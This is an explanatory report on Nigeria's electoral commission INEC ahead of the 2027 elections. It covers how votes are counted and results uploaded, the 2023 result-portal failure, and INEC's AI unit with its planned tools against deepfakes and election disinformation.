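# INEC's AI unit and the threat of deepfakes in Nigeria's 2027 elections

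## How does Nigeria vote and count, and what is INEC's part?

The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) runs Nigeria's federal and state elections, from registering voters to declaring winners. Nigerians vote for a president and the National Assembly, the federal parliament, on 16 January 2027, and for state governors and state assemblies on 6 February. INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, has warned the parties against AI-generated disinformation, and INEC now has an Artificial Intelligence Division (the AI unit) in its Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Department.

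A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to seem real. A cloned voice is AI-made speech that imitates a particular person. A cheap fake deceives without AI, for example by putting a false caption on an old video. Disinformation is false or misleading material that people spread on purpose; when they share it in good faith, it is misinformation. In a coordinated campaign, many accounts act together while posing as independent people.

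### The commission and its chairman

Under the Constitution, the president appoints INEC's chairman after consulting the Council of State, an advisory body, and the Senate confirms the choice. Amupitan, a law professor, took over in October 2025 from Mahmood Yakubu, who had led INEC for ten years. President Bola Tinubu picked Amupitan and is a candidate in January, which gives any losing candidate a reason to doubt the chairman's impartiality. Muhammadu Buhari likewise appointed Yakubu in 2015 and won re-election in a vote that Yakubu ran.

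INEC has an office in every state, in the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja and in every local government area. A Resident Electoral Commissioner heads each state office. Under Nigeria's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026), these commissioners serve five-year terms and answer to INEC, but only the president, with the support of two-thirds of the Senate, can remove them. Voters mostly deal with temporary staff. INEC plans to deploy 707,384 of them on each of the two election days, according to allAfrica's *INEC Deletes 2.4 Million Invalid Voter Data* (2026).

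### Candidates, voters and polling units

INEC's final list, published in September, has 18 presidential candidates, two of them women (Premium Times, *Tinubu, Atiku, Obi, 15 others make INEC final presidential candidates' list*, 2026). The best known are Tinubu, Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi, who finished first, second and third in 2023. To win outright, a candidate needs the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the states and the capital territory, so results from individual states can decide the outcome.

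The number of registered voters has changed several times this year. The register held 93,469,008 names before the 2023 election, according to *INEC adds 6.8 million new voters as registration exercise ends* (Fabunmi, 2026). A registration drive between August 2025 and July 2026 then collected 11,088,238 records. INEC checked them with its Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), which flags duplicate or invalid registrations, and rejected 1,277,052. The register then stood at 103,428,715, according to *INEC chairman assures Nigerians of preparedness, says 2.4m invalid voter records removed* (Onah, 2026).

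INEC then displayed the preliminary register, the draft list that voters can challenge, from 9 to 15 October, and afterwards removed another 331,608 of the new entries. By then the register was in dispute, partly over AI-generated photographs among its entries. On 9 November INEC also decided to remove about 2.4 million duplicate or invalid names from its 2011 to 2023 records, which made up the register used in 2023. Roughly one name in forty on that register was therefore duplicate or invalid. Subtracting both deletions leaves about 100.7 million voters, which Amupitan rounds to 100 million. INEC says it will publish the final certified register on 15 December.

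Turnout fell from 53.7 per cent of registered voters in 2011 to 26.7 per cent in 2023, when about 25 million people voted.

INEC listed 176,846 polling units for the 2023 election. INEC's *Innovations in Electoral Technology* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 200,000 "electoral locations". For 2027, INEC has cut the threshold for a polling unit from 1,250 voters to 850 and bought 57,000 more accreditation devices, according to allAfrica's *INEC to Release New Voter Register* (2026).

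### One vote, from the queue to the result sheet

A voter goes to the one polling unit INEC has assigned them and hands their permanent voter card to the presiding officer. The officer checks the voter with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a portable device that reads the card and compares the voter's fingerprint or face with the data captured at registration. The card reader that INEC introduced in 2015 checked only fingerprints. It often failed in rural areas, where many people have worn fingertips, and INEC acknowledges that legitimate voters were turned away. If a fingerprint doesn't match, the officer can now use BVAS to check the voter's face.

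On 28 November INEC rehearsed this process at 17,676 polling units, about a tenth of the total. Reports of the same speech by Amupitan differ on how fast the BVAS device worked. Onah reports 30 to 45 seconds per voter in most locations, while allAfrica reports under 25. If a BVAS breaks down on election day and no replacement arrives, the officer cannot use a paper list instead. INEC must cancel the vote in that unit, and it schedules a new one within 24 hours if the missing votes could substantially affect the final result.

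Voters mark a paper ballot in private and drop it into a box in public view. After voting closes, the presiding officer counts the ballots and announces the figures on the spot. A candidate or party agent can demand one recount. If the polling unit has more votes than accredited voters, the officer must cancel its result. Otherwise, the officer writes each candidate's score on the result sheet, Form EC8A, then signs and stamps it, and any party agents present countersign.

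The result then travels by two routes, which matters a good deal for fakes. A scanned image of the sheet goes to the INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV), a public website where anyone can look up a polling unit. The paper sheet goes to a collation centre, where officials add its figures to those from other sheets, and only this route produces the official total.

### The upload to IReV

For 2027, INEC has added a step before the upload in which the officer must type the figures from the paper sheet into an electronic version of the form, e-EC8A, on the BVAS. The device compares them with the number of voters it accredited and blocks the upload if they do not tally, so that the officer can correct a mistake. Victoria Eta-Messi, INEC's director of voter education and publicity, said the step was added because some polling officials had uploaded images "that were far from being an election result"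 (allAfrica, *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation*, 2026). Where there is no connection, the BVAS stores the result and sends it when the internet returns, according to *INEC reveals what happens to election results uploaded offline* (Agbo, 2026).

The check should catch impossible totals, but it may not stop an officer who invents a score within the number of accredited voters and enters the same false figure on both forms. Preventing that still depends on an older safeguard, party agents who watched the count and would refuse to sign.

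The new form has also been challenged on legal grounds. At a National Assembly hearing on 30 November, Clement Nwankwo of the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre, a Nigerian campaign group, called it "unknown to law" and warned that it could allow manipulation. INEC replied that the electronic form is only for verification and that the paper sheet remains the primary document, according to allAfrica's *NASS Panel, PLAC Query INEC for Introducing New Result Verification Form* (2026). The next day, however, Amupitan told party leaders that the Act supports the electronic form and that INEC would keep the paper one as a fallback, according to allAfrica's account of that meeting. INEC could have been clearer about which form takes precedence, with the vote six weeks away.

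### Collation and declaration

The presiding officer takes the paper sheet, under guard, to a collation centre. Officials there add up the results from all the polling units in a ward, and the totals then go to the local government area, the state and, for the presidency, a national centre in Abuja. Officials record the ward totals on form EC8B, the local government totals on EC8C and the state totals on EC8D.

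None of those three will appear on IReV. Lawrence Bayode, who directs INEC's ICT Department, explained why in allAfrica's *Why We Can't Upload Ward, LG Results* (2026): "We have not built the system; we have not tested the system." Anyone with enough time can add up the polling-unit sheets and compare the sum with the declared result, but if the two differ, the portal will not show at which level the numbers changed.

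Before announcing a total, collation officers must confirm that its votes and number of accredited voters match what the polling units recorded and transmitted. In a dispute, they check the original sheet, the accreditation device and the transmitted data, and collate again if the total is wrong.

The INEC chairman is the returning officer for the presidential election and declares the winner. INEC can review a declaration within seven days if its officials report that someone made it under duress or knowingly broke the collation rules. After that, a losing candidate has to go to court. The whole process can take days, and for much of that time scattered polling-unit results circulate while there is no official winner.

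### What the Electoral Act 2026 changed

Tinubu signed the Act on 18 February 2026. Under the previous law, from 2022, INEC could choose how to transmit results, and publishing them on IReV was its own policy. Section 60(3) of the new Act requires the presiding officer to send the result to IReV after signing and stamping Form EC8A. Wilful refusal is now an offence.

As an exception, the same subsection makes the signed paper sheet the primary source for collation and declaration if "communication failure" prevents the upload.

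Critics think the exception is too loose. According to theexplainednews in *The Electoral Act 2026*, Mike Igini, a former INEC commissioner, is among those who object that the Act sets no deadline for the upload. Section 60 indeed puts the upload after the signing without a time limit, and it does not name anyone to decide whether a communication failure really occurred. An officer could leave with the papers, upload the sheet hours later and still claim to have complied.

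The exception also does not cover cases where an upload succeeds but the image on IReV differs from the paper sheet at the collation centre. Since the image is a scan of the sheet, a mismatch would suggest that someone had altered a sheet or uploaded the wrong one. These cases fall under the dispute procedure, where the original sheet and the transmitted figures both count as evidence.

Uploading results to IReV is now compulsory, but INEC still does not add up votes there. When the Senate leader, Opeyemi Bamidele, presented the law, he said that the portal exists for transparency and that electronic collation would be a separate project (Advocate, *NASS imposes jail terms on erring RECs, mandates E-Transmission*, 2026). Festus Okoye, another former INEC commissioner, drew the same distinction in October with the last presidential election in mind, and asked for more public education about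 it (Ede, *IReV uploads different from results transmission for physical collation*, 2026).

### The 2023 failure and trust in INEC

On 25 February 2023 Nigerians voted for president and National Assembly at the same polling units, and officials used the same devices for both elections. INEC had promised to put the result sheets on IReV in real time. The National Assembly sheets went up, but the presidential sheets were delayed and then appeared slowly over the following days. Officials went ahead with collation on paper, and Yakubu declared Tinubu the winner on 1 March. Atiku and Obi challenged the result in court and lost.

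INEC has given more than one explanation. Its official report on the election described a configuration fault in which the system filed result sheets by state but had no state under which to file those from the presidential race, which treats the whole country as one constituency. In November 2026 Eta-Messi said that the volume of data from the presidential election had contributed, and that INEC had never tested the system at national scale. The November rehearsal was meant to provide that test. Both accounts could be true, but volume alone does not easily explain the failure, because the National Assembly sheets came from the same places on the same day and were uploaded successfully. Inibehe Effiong, a lawyer in the same public discussion as Eta-Messi, rejected the lack of a test as an excuse and complained that INEC had taken far too long to explain itself, allAfrica reports.

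For several days the public could not check the most important result in the country against the sheets, and people came up with their own explanations. This was damaging whether or not there was any hacking or tampering.

INEC goes into the 2027 vote with little public trust. Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civic group that observes elections, presented a survey on 7 October 2026 in which only 34 per cent of respondents expressed confidence in INEC. The survey sampled 2,470 adults across all 36 states and the capital territory, according to allAfrica's *'84% Intend to Vote, but Only 41 Percent Committed'* (2026). If a fake result or a cloned voice circulates in January, INEC will probably have to issue the denial, even though about two-thirds of respondents did not express confidence in the commission.

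## What did INEC announce in November 2026, and is the AI unit new?

On 25 November 2026 INEC told a conference in Abuja that it had set up an AI unit to tackle misinformation and manipulated content before the elections. INEC had approved the unit on 22 May 2025, under its previous chairman, although Premium Times and other outlets reported the announcement as a new step. Amupitan had already mentioned the unit in at least four speeches since September.

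### The speech of 25 November

The conference was the Nigeria Election Risks and Readiness Summit 2026. Its organiser, the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), supports Nigerian news media and runs the fact-checking project DUBAWA. Adedayo Oketola, Amupitan's chief press secretary, spoke on the chairman's behalf. Mariya Shuaibu Suleiman (2026) covered the speech for Premium Times in *INEC sets up AI unit to combat election misinformation*, which allAfrica republished the next day.

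Amupitan said INEC is improving its ability to detect and respond to deepfakes, cloned voices and fabricated videos. He warned that such material could damage confidence in the elections, keep people from voting and set off panic or communal violence, particularly when a coordinated campaign spreads it. INEC also promised to work more closely with news organisations, fact-checkers and civic groups so that accurate information reaches the public quickly.

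The threats he named all involve fabricated or altered material. The article does not mention old false stories that people recirculate, which require no AI. A unit that looked only for AI-made content would miss them.

The article also doesn't give a date for the unit's creation. It says INEC "has established" a division, which could mean last week or last year, but the headline writers took it to mean that the unit was new.

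### The decision of May 2025

INEC approved the AI division at its weekly meeting, on a Thursday. Sam Olumekun, the national commissioner in charge of voter education, announced the decision in a statement the same day, and Akinwale (2025) reported it on the Friday in *INEC Approves Creation of AI Division*. Arise News' *INEC Approves Creation of AI Department to Check False Narratives* quotes the statement at length. INEC placed the new division under its ICT Department, where Amupitan located the unit in 2026, so the two are almost certainly the same body.

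Mahmood Yakubu still led INEC at the time, and eight days later he spoke as chairman at the swearing-in of six Resident Electoral Commissioners (*Remarks by the Chairman, Independent National Electoral Commission*, 2025). An Arizona State University profile of INEC's work with AI also dates the division's formal establishment to May 2025.

The 2025 statement on the division's approval gives no date for staff to start work. Amupitan may have called the unit "established" in 2026 because by then it was operating, not just approved. If so, his wording was fair, but INEC let much of the pre-election period pass before the unit was running.

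The decision drew some attention in 2025. News Central's *Nigeria, Kenya Turn to Artificial Intelligence for Fairer Elections* reports that Yiaga Africa, in its newsletter, called it a landmark but asked, "will innovation translate into transparency?"

### What INEC has said since

INEC's main public statements on the unit and on AI-made fakes run as follows:

- 22 May 2025: INEC approves the AI unit.
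- Early September 2026: Sani Adams, a national commissioner, speaks for Amupitan at a conference of communication scholars in Abuja and warns that AI disinformation threatens the election's credibility, according to Arise News' *AI disinformation threatens election credibility, INEC warns*.
- 24 September 2026: Amupitan tells the All Nigeria Editors Conference in Enugu that INEC has established an AI Division within its ICT Department. Innocent (2026), in *INEC deploys AI to detect errors, fake results*, reports that he also listed the fakes he expected, among them forged letters postponing the vote and cloned audio of orders to tamper with voting devices.
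- 6 October 2026: At a press conference marking 100 days to the vote, Amupitan mentions the division again. He says that AI has made it cheap to fake officials' voices, result sheets and letterheads, according to Ajayi (2026), in *INEC integrates AI for election results, cybersecurity*.
- 14 October 2026: Amupitan tells a forum organised by Yiaga Africa that INEC has established an AI unit, and that it is still finalising its rules for using AI. allAfrica's *AI Won't Decide Outcome of 2027 General Election* (2026) carries the report.
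- 2 November 2026: Amupitan speaks at the "Beyond the Ballot" summit in Abuja. The Nigerian Observer's *INEC Sets Up AI Unit, Deploys ChatGPT to Tackle Election Disinformation* (2026) presents the unit as a new development.
- 25 November 2026: Oketola delivers the speech at the CJID summit, and the unit makes headlines again.
- 2 December 2026: Amupitan warns that people routinely combine AI tools with coordinated campaigns to confuse voters about how to vote, according to Qosim Suleiman (2026), in *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts*.

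Amupitan had already described the unit to a hall full of editors in September, but some of their newspapers still treated it as news in November.

The Nigerian Observer's claim about ChatGPT calls for more caution. Two other accounts of the 2 November speech, allAfrica's *INEC Chairman Says AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2026) and Innocent's *AI can strengthen democracy, not threaten it* (2026), do not mention ChatGPT and describe INEC as still considering or preparing the use of AI in running elections. The Observer may have reported a detail that the others left out, but it would be odd for two reporters to overlook the commission's use of a commercial chatbot against disinformation.

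### From logistics to deepfakes

In 2025 fakes were a smaller part of INEC's reasons for the unit. Olumekun's statement acknowledged concern about AI being used "to spread fake news or manipulate content online", then listed the benefits INEC hoped to gain: better decisions based on data, early detection of risks, automated services for voters, and mapping tools for distributing materials and allocating polling units.

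According to the statement, the unit would coordinate INEC's spending on technology and bring its use of AI under central control. It would also help with decisions, risk management and contact with voters, and strengthen the credibility of elections through prediction, automation and "intelligent safeguards". That last phrase could equally cover a deepfake detector or software that looks for duplicate voters. The only direct commitment on harmful uses of AI was a general one, to reduce its "negative impact on elections".

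Even then, news outlets shifted the emphasis to false information. Arise News put false narratives in its headline, and TheCable similarly titled its report *INEC creates AI unit to enhance electoral processes, tackle fake news*. The News Agency of Nigeria also distorted the statement, but differently. Oloniruha's report for the agency, *INEC creates AI division to harness elections*, has Olumekun saying that AI "had also helped" with voter services and mapping, whereas the statement described these as benefits INEC wanted to obtain.

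By late 2026 deepfakes and cloned voices dominated INEC's warnings, and the November report introduced the unit as a way to fight misinformation. But INEC had kept the earlier purposes. On 14 October Amupitan spoke at length about using AI to plan delivery routes from traffic, weather and security data, and to predict which supplies each area would need. On 2 November he said AI "is not an enemy of democracy" and again promoted it for registration and logistics.

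The unit's remit therefore looks much as it did in 2025, but INEC now talks more about one part of it, probably mainly because the election is approaching. This shift in emphasis matters for judging readiness because INEC set up a general technology office, while the public now hears about it as a deepfake unit. People who expect it to catch every cloned voice in January may be expecting more than INEC designed it to do.

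In a speech reported by Peoples Gazette, Amupitan promised that INEC would fight disinformation with better and faster information rather than restrictions on legitimate journalism or dissent.

### Did the voter register prompt the unit?

Another explanation for the unit appeared on the day of the CJID speech. *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), which allAfrica reprinted from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports that INEC was investigating suspected AI-generated photographs in its preliminary register. "To this end", it says, Amupitan announced a dedicated unit to monitor AI threats and detect deepfakes.

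This cannot explain the unit's origin, because INEC approved the unit about three months before starting the August 2025 registration drive and more than sixteen months before displaying the preliminary register on 9 October 2026. Amupitan had also mentioned the unit before that display, on 24 September and 6 October.

INEC could still have given an existing unit a part in the investigation, and Deutsche Welle may have been describing that loosely, but its article gives no detail to support this reading. Reports of the 2 November speech may have added to the confusion, because both allAfrica and Innocent put Amupitan's remarks on AI next to background on the register photographs, though neither said that one had led to the other.

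### The other safeguards in the speech

The summit's main panel was about electoral violence and security, and most of the measures in INEC's speech concern those subjects or running polling units. INEC is buying 57,000 new BVAS devices and replacing the batteries in the older ones. Both steps protect voter accreditation, which cannot be done on paper if a device fails.

Cutting the number of voters per device from 1,250 to 850 helps prevent long queues, as does INEC's plan to give larger polling units more devices. Amupitan said he expected the change to reduce accreditation time to between one and two minutes. A shorter queue does not make the device faster, so this figure presumably also depends on the new equipment.

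INEC has extended registration for its temporary staff, about 1.41 million across the two election days, from two weeks to two and a half. It aims to have enough people to open and properly run every polling unit. Climate-controlled stores in the states are meant to keep election materials in good condition until INEC needs them.

The last two measures deal with security. INEC uses its Election Risk Management tool to identify places where violence or other disruption is likely and to decide where security forces should go. It also works with the police and other agencies, through the Inter-Agency Consultative Committee on Election Security, on threats before, during and after the vote.

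Part of this passage seems to be out of date. The article says the risk tool "would" guide security in the 2026 election for governor of Osun State. INEC had scheduled that election for 8 August, according to Amupitan's *Remarks by the Honourable Chairman, Independent National Electoral Commission*, and by September he was speaking of it in the past tense. Either the speech reused older text or the report used the wrong tense. This is another, if minor, reason not to treat everything in the November announcement as new.

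### How long would 850 voters take?

The accreditation figures allow a rough check on whether the queues would clear within polling hours. In 2023 polling units were open for six hours, from 8.30 a.m. to 2.30 p.m., although anyone already in the queue at closing time could still vote. Turnout that year was about 27 per cent.

| Voters assigned to one device | Turnout | Voters who come | At one minute each | At two minutes each |
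|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 100% | 850 | 14 h 10 min | 28 h 20 min |
| 850 | 27% | 230 | 3 h 50 min | 7 h 40 min |
| 1,250 | 27% | 338 | 5 h 38 min | 11 h 16 min |

If everyone voted, a device with 850 voters could not process them all in six hours, whether each took one minute or two. At 2023's turnout, it would finish comfortably at one minute per voter but run about an hour and forty minutes over at two. The reduction is worthwhile because the old limit of 1,250 would have left almost no slack at that turnout, even at one minute each.

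These are also the busiest cases that INEC's limit allows. If about 100.7 million voters were spread evenly across 176,846 polling units, each unit would have roughly 570. At 27 per cent turnout, about 154 of them would come, and one device would need between two and a half and just over five hours to process them.

The rehearsal on 28 November, three days after the speech, was faster. At the quickest reported speed, 25 seconds per voter, a device could accredit all 850 voters in just under six hours. But a rehearsal lacks the crowds, worn-out batteries and arguments of a real election day, so one to two minutes per voter seems a safer basis for planning. The calculation also assumes that voters arrive at an even pace from opening time. Late delivery of materials would shorten the day, and a rush of voters would lengthen the queue.

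### Which of these measures help against deepfakes?

Devices, batteries, storage and temporary staff don't detect or correct fakes, but they may help indirectly. Voters who see working devices and short queues at their polling unit have a reason to doubt a false report that voting has collapsed, at least if it concerns their own area.

The risk tool is more relevant to the threat of deepfakes. At a workshop on election risk in Lagos in late October, INEC's commissioner for the state, Ayobami Salami, listed misinformation and disinformation among the risks to the 2027 elections, alongside equipment failure and logistics delays, according to The Nigerian Observer's *INEC tasks officers, stakeholders on risks mitigation* (2026). INEC's planners therefore treat false information as something that can disrupt an election in a particular place. But identifying vulnerable areas in advance is a different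 task from detecting a cloned voice as it starts to spread.

The security committee could be useful when a fake threatens to cause violence. Nigeria's police chief, Olatunji Disu, has warned that fabricated videos and doctored audio could provoke violence, and that false information can be used to attack an election without firearms. If a video appears to show gunmen at a polling unit, the police can check whether it is true, and INEC needs a quick way to ask them. Some preparation is local, such as the risk workshop INEC held in Edo State on 29 October for its electoral officers and members of the state's security committee, according to allAfrica's *Prepare for Risks, INEC Tells Electoral Officers* (2026).

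Apart from the AI unit, INEC's promise to work with news organisations and fact-checkers is the part of the speech most relevant to deepfakes, but it is also among the vaguest as reported. INEC gave figures for its new devices, the voters assigned to each device and its temporary staff, but did not say how many people work in the AI unit or how quickly it could respond to a fake.

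## What is the AI unit meant to do, and which of its tools exist?

The AI unit advises the rest of INEC on artificial intelligence and coordinates its AI projects. INEC already uses AI to check the voter register and is introducing it to check result sheets. But its main tool against deepfakes, a platform for spotting disinformation online, was still in development when INEC last described it in detail. INEC has not announced that the platform is running.

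The fullest public account of the unit is a case study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy and elections. It appears online as Arizona State University's *Country Profile* of Nigeria and cites pages that the researchers consulted in March 2026. They interviewed AI specialists at INEC and checked their answers against internal documents and public sources. International IDEA produced the study in partnership with INEC, so it is a good guide to INEC's plans but not an independent test of the tools.

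### An adviser in the ICT Department

The AI unit is a division of the ICT Department, alongside three others that handle information technology, network communications and management information systems. Under the AI Roadmap, INEC's plan for using AI in 2025–2027, the unit has the coordinating role that INEC announced in May 2025 and provides expertise to other departments.

A project starts when another department has a problem, for example, if the staff who send out election materials keep running short of vehicles. INEC assesses what they need, and the AI unit drafts a proposal that describes what an AI tool would do, the limits on its use and any legal or ethical risks. A committee responsible for technology and the voter register reviews the proposal, and the full Commission must approve it before work begins.

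This is a sensible way to choose software, but it has little to do with responding to a fake on election day. The unit's published role does not include issuing denials or asking social media companies to remove posts, so other INEC staff would presumably have to do both. INEC has not said who will operate the new platform, but it could be the Voter Education and Publicity Department, which already runs INEC's media-monitoring software with support from the ICT Department.

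The first four tools in this table are the four pilot projects named in the AI Roadmap. The others are tools that INEC already uses or has said it is introducing.

| Tool | Purpose | Last reported status | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation Detection Platform | Find false stories on social media and news sites | In development; INEC still listed a similar platform as a plan in May | About March 2026; May 2026 |
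| AskINEC | Answer voters' questions | Under review, with a demonstration online | About March 2026 |
| Polling Resource Optimization Engine | Plan deliveries, materials and staffing | Under consideration; INEC later said it had tested some logistics systems | About March 2026; October 2026 |
| Knowledge Intelligence System | Search INEC's internal documents for staff | In development | About March 2026 |
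| AI check of result sheets | Compare the sheet with the figures submitted | Reported as a proposed application | 22 October 2026 |
| ABIS | Flag duplicate or invalid registrations | In use | October 2026 |
| Media Trend Tool | Track election coverage by keyword | In use | July 2025 |
| INECTrainingBot | Train election officials | Available on Telegram | 2025 |

### How the Disinformation Detection Platform would handle a fake

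Suppose that on the morning of 16 January a recording appears on X in which a clone of a Resident Electoral Commissioner's voice tells polling staff to put away their BVAS devices and accredit voters by hand.

The platform would first have to find the post. INEC wants it to scan social media and news outlets in real time, so it could find the recording quickly if X is among the sites it covers, but INEC has not published a list. The platform probably could not see the same recording in a private WhatsApp group, because WhatsApp encrypts messages between users. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), a government regulator, faces the same limit in its own monitoring. Its representative told a meeting of regulators in May that NITDA searches public online spaces and does not intercept private encrypted messages (Alor and Eweje, 2026, *Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on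 Information Integrity*).

Next, the software would flag the post as suspicious. INEC calls this "intelligent flagging" but has not explained the criteria. A caption containing "INEC" and "BVAS" would be easy to match. If the post had no caption, the software would have to transcribe the speech, in whatever language the speaker used, before it could identify the recording as election-related. Judging whether the voice is a clone is a separate and harder task, although INEC could do a simpler check by phoning the commissioner to ask whether the recording is real.

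The platform would then automatically alert fact-checkers and coalitions of election observers. This could save time, since fact-checkers would not have to find the recording themselves and INEC could tell them straight away whether the order was real. But the alert would be of little use if nobody at INEC was available to answer them.

Meanwhile, INEC's managers would follow events on a dashboard. INEC plans for the platform to analyse trends, which might show whether a story is spreading or fading. The analysis could also help expose a coordinated campaign, for example if hundreds of accounts posted the recording with the same caption within a few minutes. The managers would still have to decide whether to respond, because a public denial can spread a rumour to people who had not heard it.

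### Is the detection platform running?

The most detailed update since International IDEA's case study came at the regulators' meeting in Lagos on 12–13 May 2026. Alor and Eweje report that Bayode, INEC's ICT director, listed the commission's operational plans for the elections, which included deploying a "real-time Election Information Monitoring System" and developing an "AI-driven Election Information Integrity Platform". Neither name matches that of the detection platform in the AI Roadmap. INEC may have renamed the platform or split it in two, but it was still describing this kind of tool as a plan eight months before the vote.

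INEC has since spoken about the threat more often than about the platform. According to allAfrica's report of the 25 November speech, INEC was still "strengthening its capacity", which suggests work in progress. INEC could have finished the platform without announcing it, but it has publicised its AI unit so often that it would have little reason to keep quiet about the unit's main tool.

INEC already has a tool for following the news, the Media Trend Tool, which it approved in 2024. The tool uses chosen keywords to collect news articles, blog posts and online commentary, and displays the results on a dashboard. Before that, staff monitored individual media outlets and social media platforms by hand, which was slow and poorly coordinated. In a 2025 book on its technology, INEC says the tool has greatly improved media monitoring, but gives no example of a false story that staff caught with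 it. The planned platform would cover social media more directly and bring in fact-checkers.

Other agencies also monitor the internet. NITDA has used its Election Monitoring Situation Room in three election cycles, with AI tools that search public sources for harmful election content. It shares what it finds with INEC and other bodies. NITDA says it has dealt with more than 500 misinformation incidents, but it did not explain what counts as an incident, so the figure is hard to judge. Bayode said INEC also works with the National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre, under the Office of the National Security Adviser, to monitor and respond to disinformation.

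These arrangements make the lack of a finished INEC platform less serious. If NITDA spots the fake recording of the commissioner and reaches the right person at INEC within minutes, it matters little whose software found it. Removing the post could take longer, because NITDA says social media companies may need hours or more to act on a request.

### AskINEC, the chatbot for voters

AskINEC would answer voters' questions about elections. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that if a voter asks what to bring to the polling unit, the software first searches INEC-approved documents for the most relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, rather than relying only on what it learned in training.

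This makes invented answers less likely, but the search can still find the wrong passage, or the model can misstate the right one. Answers can also be out of date if the documents are. If INEC postponed voting in one area because materials had not arrived, AskINEC could keep giving the old date until someone updated the documents.

The same weakness limits AskINEC's use against fakes. A voter who receives a forged letter postponing the election could get the official date from the chatbot, but it could not confirm that the letter was a forgery unless INEC had added a denial to the documents.

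According to the Arizona State University profile, INEC has introduced quality checks and an approval process for certain content. Staff can escalate wrong or misleading answers, and the deadline for action depends on how urgent the problem is. At the time of the profile, INEC was still reviewing the chatbot's development, but a demonstration of what users would see was already online.

The first version will work only in English. INEC plans to add Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, as well as voice search for people with impaired vision, but has given no dates. An English-only service would miss many of the voters who have the most trouble checking rumours elsewhere. Other Nigerian projects are working on the language problem, including GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot for government information in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, is a partner in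 that project.

INEC's existing INECTrainingBot is a separate product that election staff use for training at any hour. INEC introduced it on Telegram before the 2025 election for governor of Anambra State, according to Fintter's *INEC unveils AI-powered virtual assistant ahead of Anambra gov election*. It shows that INEC can launch a bot, but helping to train officials is a much easier task than answering the public during a disputed election.

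### The two pilots for INEC's own staff

INEC wants the Polling Resource Optimization Engine to predict turnout, estimate what each polling unit will need and choose delivery routes. On 14 October Amupitan illustrated the logistical difficulty with Kabi, a ward in the capital territory that can take about three hours to reach and has little network coverage. INEC would use the forecasts to allocate "non-sensitive" materials. That category normally excludes ballot papers and result sheets, so a bad forecast should not leave a polling unit without ballots.

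According to allAfrica, Amupitan said that INEC had tested some logistics systems in elections since he took office, and that materials had arrived earlier and voting had started sooner. He did not name the optimiser or give figures. Better planning by staff or easier terrain could also explain the improvement.

The Knowledge Intelligence System would let INEC staff search the commission's policy documents and operational archives. It uses the same method as AskINEC and would cite the source of each answer, so that a lawyer or an electoral officer could check the original. Staff could use it to find the rule that a forged instruction contradicts, but INEC mainly wants it for research and to help staff follow the rules.

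INEC plans to host this system on a private cloud. The *Policy on Election Technology Acquisition and Deployment (PETAD)* (2025) requires INEC to keep its systems and data on equipment it owns, unless the Commission approves an exception. INEC told the May meeting that it already runs one server on Amazon's cloud service, in addition to one at its headquarters and one for disaster recovery.

### How the AI check of result sheets works

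This check is separate from the four pilots. It would go further than the BVAS accreditation check by comparing the typed figures with the paper result sheet and its scanned image before collation begins. Reading handwritten scores from an image usually requires AI, though comparing two numbers does not.

In this invented example, a BVAS has accredited 230 voters, and the officer accidentally swaps two parties' scores while typing.

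| | Paper sheet | Figures typed into the BVAS |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 96 | 81 |
| Party B | 81 | 96 |
| Party C | 38 | 38 |
| Rejected ballots | 5 | 5 |
| Total ballots | 220 | 220 |

Both totals are 220, which is below the number of accredited voters, so checking them only against accreditation would not reveal the error. But the typed figures show Party A losing by 15 votes when it actually won by 15. Software that read the scanned sheet would detect that the officer had typed 81 instead of 96 and block the upload.

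A human must then resolve the difference before the result can go to IReV, according to Bayode in *INEC explores AI to improve election results* (Agbo, 2026). In this case, the officer would check the signed sheet, correct the two typed scores and resubmit the result. The software does not choose the correct score or declare a winner. Amupitan has said that every automated check remains subject to what Innocent's report calls "human auditing and legal verification".

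False alarms would be harder to handle. If the software misread a smudged 1 as a 7, the typed figures would be right, but INEC has not explained how the officer could confirm them or who would settle an objection from party agents. Even if the software wrongly stopped one result in a hundred, it would hold up almost 1,800 presidential result sheets across 176,846 polling units.

It is also unclear where the check takes place. Bayode said it happens before transmission, which suggests that it runs on the BVAS. On 14 October, Amupitan described algorithms that examine uploaded results before INEC's results system accepts them, which suggests a central server. INEC may plan to do both. The difference matters in places without a network, because a check on the device could warn the officer of a mistake while the party agents are still there, whereas a central check might find it hours later,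 after everyone has gone home.

Wherever it runs, the check would miss a false score that an officer enters on both forms, as the accreditation check would. It covers only the first stage, so it would also miss a figure that someone changed during ward or state collation. It would not examine a fake result sheet that circulates only on social media.

INEC also wants to use AI on results in other ways. Amupitan said algorithms could pick out unusual voting patterns and poor images. This might catch uploads that show no result. INEC has also prioritised monitoring whether uploads are complete and how the system performs at its busiest. In 2023, such monitoring could have alerted staff early to the missing presidential result sheets, though they would still have had to fix the fault.

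### Is INEC already using the check?

INEC's accounts of its progress are hard to reconcile. International IDEA described the check as one of INEC's current uses of AI. On 24 September, Amupitan said that INEC had "commenced deploying" AI tools in results management, but on 6 October he said that they "are being integrated" (Babalola, 2026, *INEC moves to use AI in election result verification*). By 22 October, Agbo was reporting that INEC was exploring practical uses of AI and that the check was one of the "proposed applications".

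Parts of the system may work while others are unfinished, which would explain some of the confusion. Agbo's report is the latest of the four and draws on remarks by Bayode, whose department is responsible for the technology, so it is safer to treat the check as incomplete until INEC shows otherwise. INEC has not said whether the November rehearsal included the check.

### What INEC has not disclosed

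INEC has not disclosed the AI unit's staff numbers or budget. It has named no suppliers for the four pilots and published no results from them. It has not said which languages the detection platform will cover, what its error rate is or how quickly INEC aims to respond to an alert. The lack of staff numbers is especially awkward because a real-time platform needs people on duty overnight, and collation can last for days.

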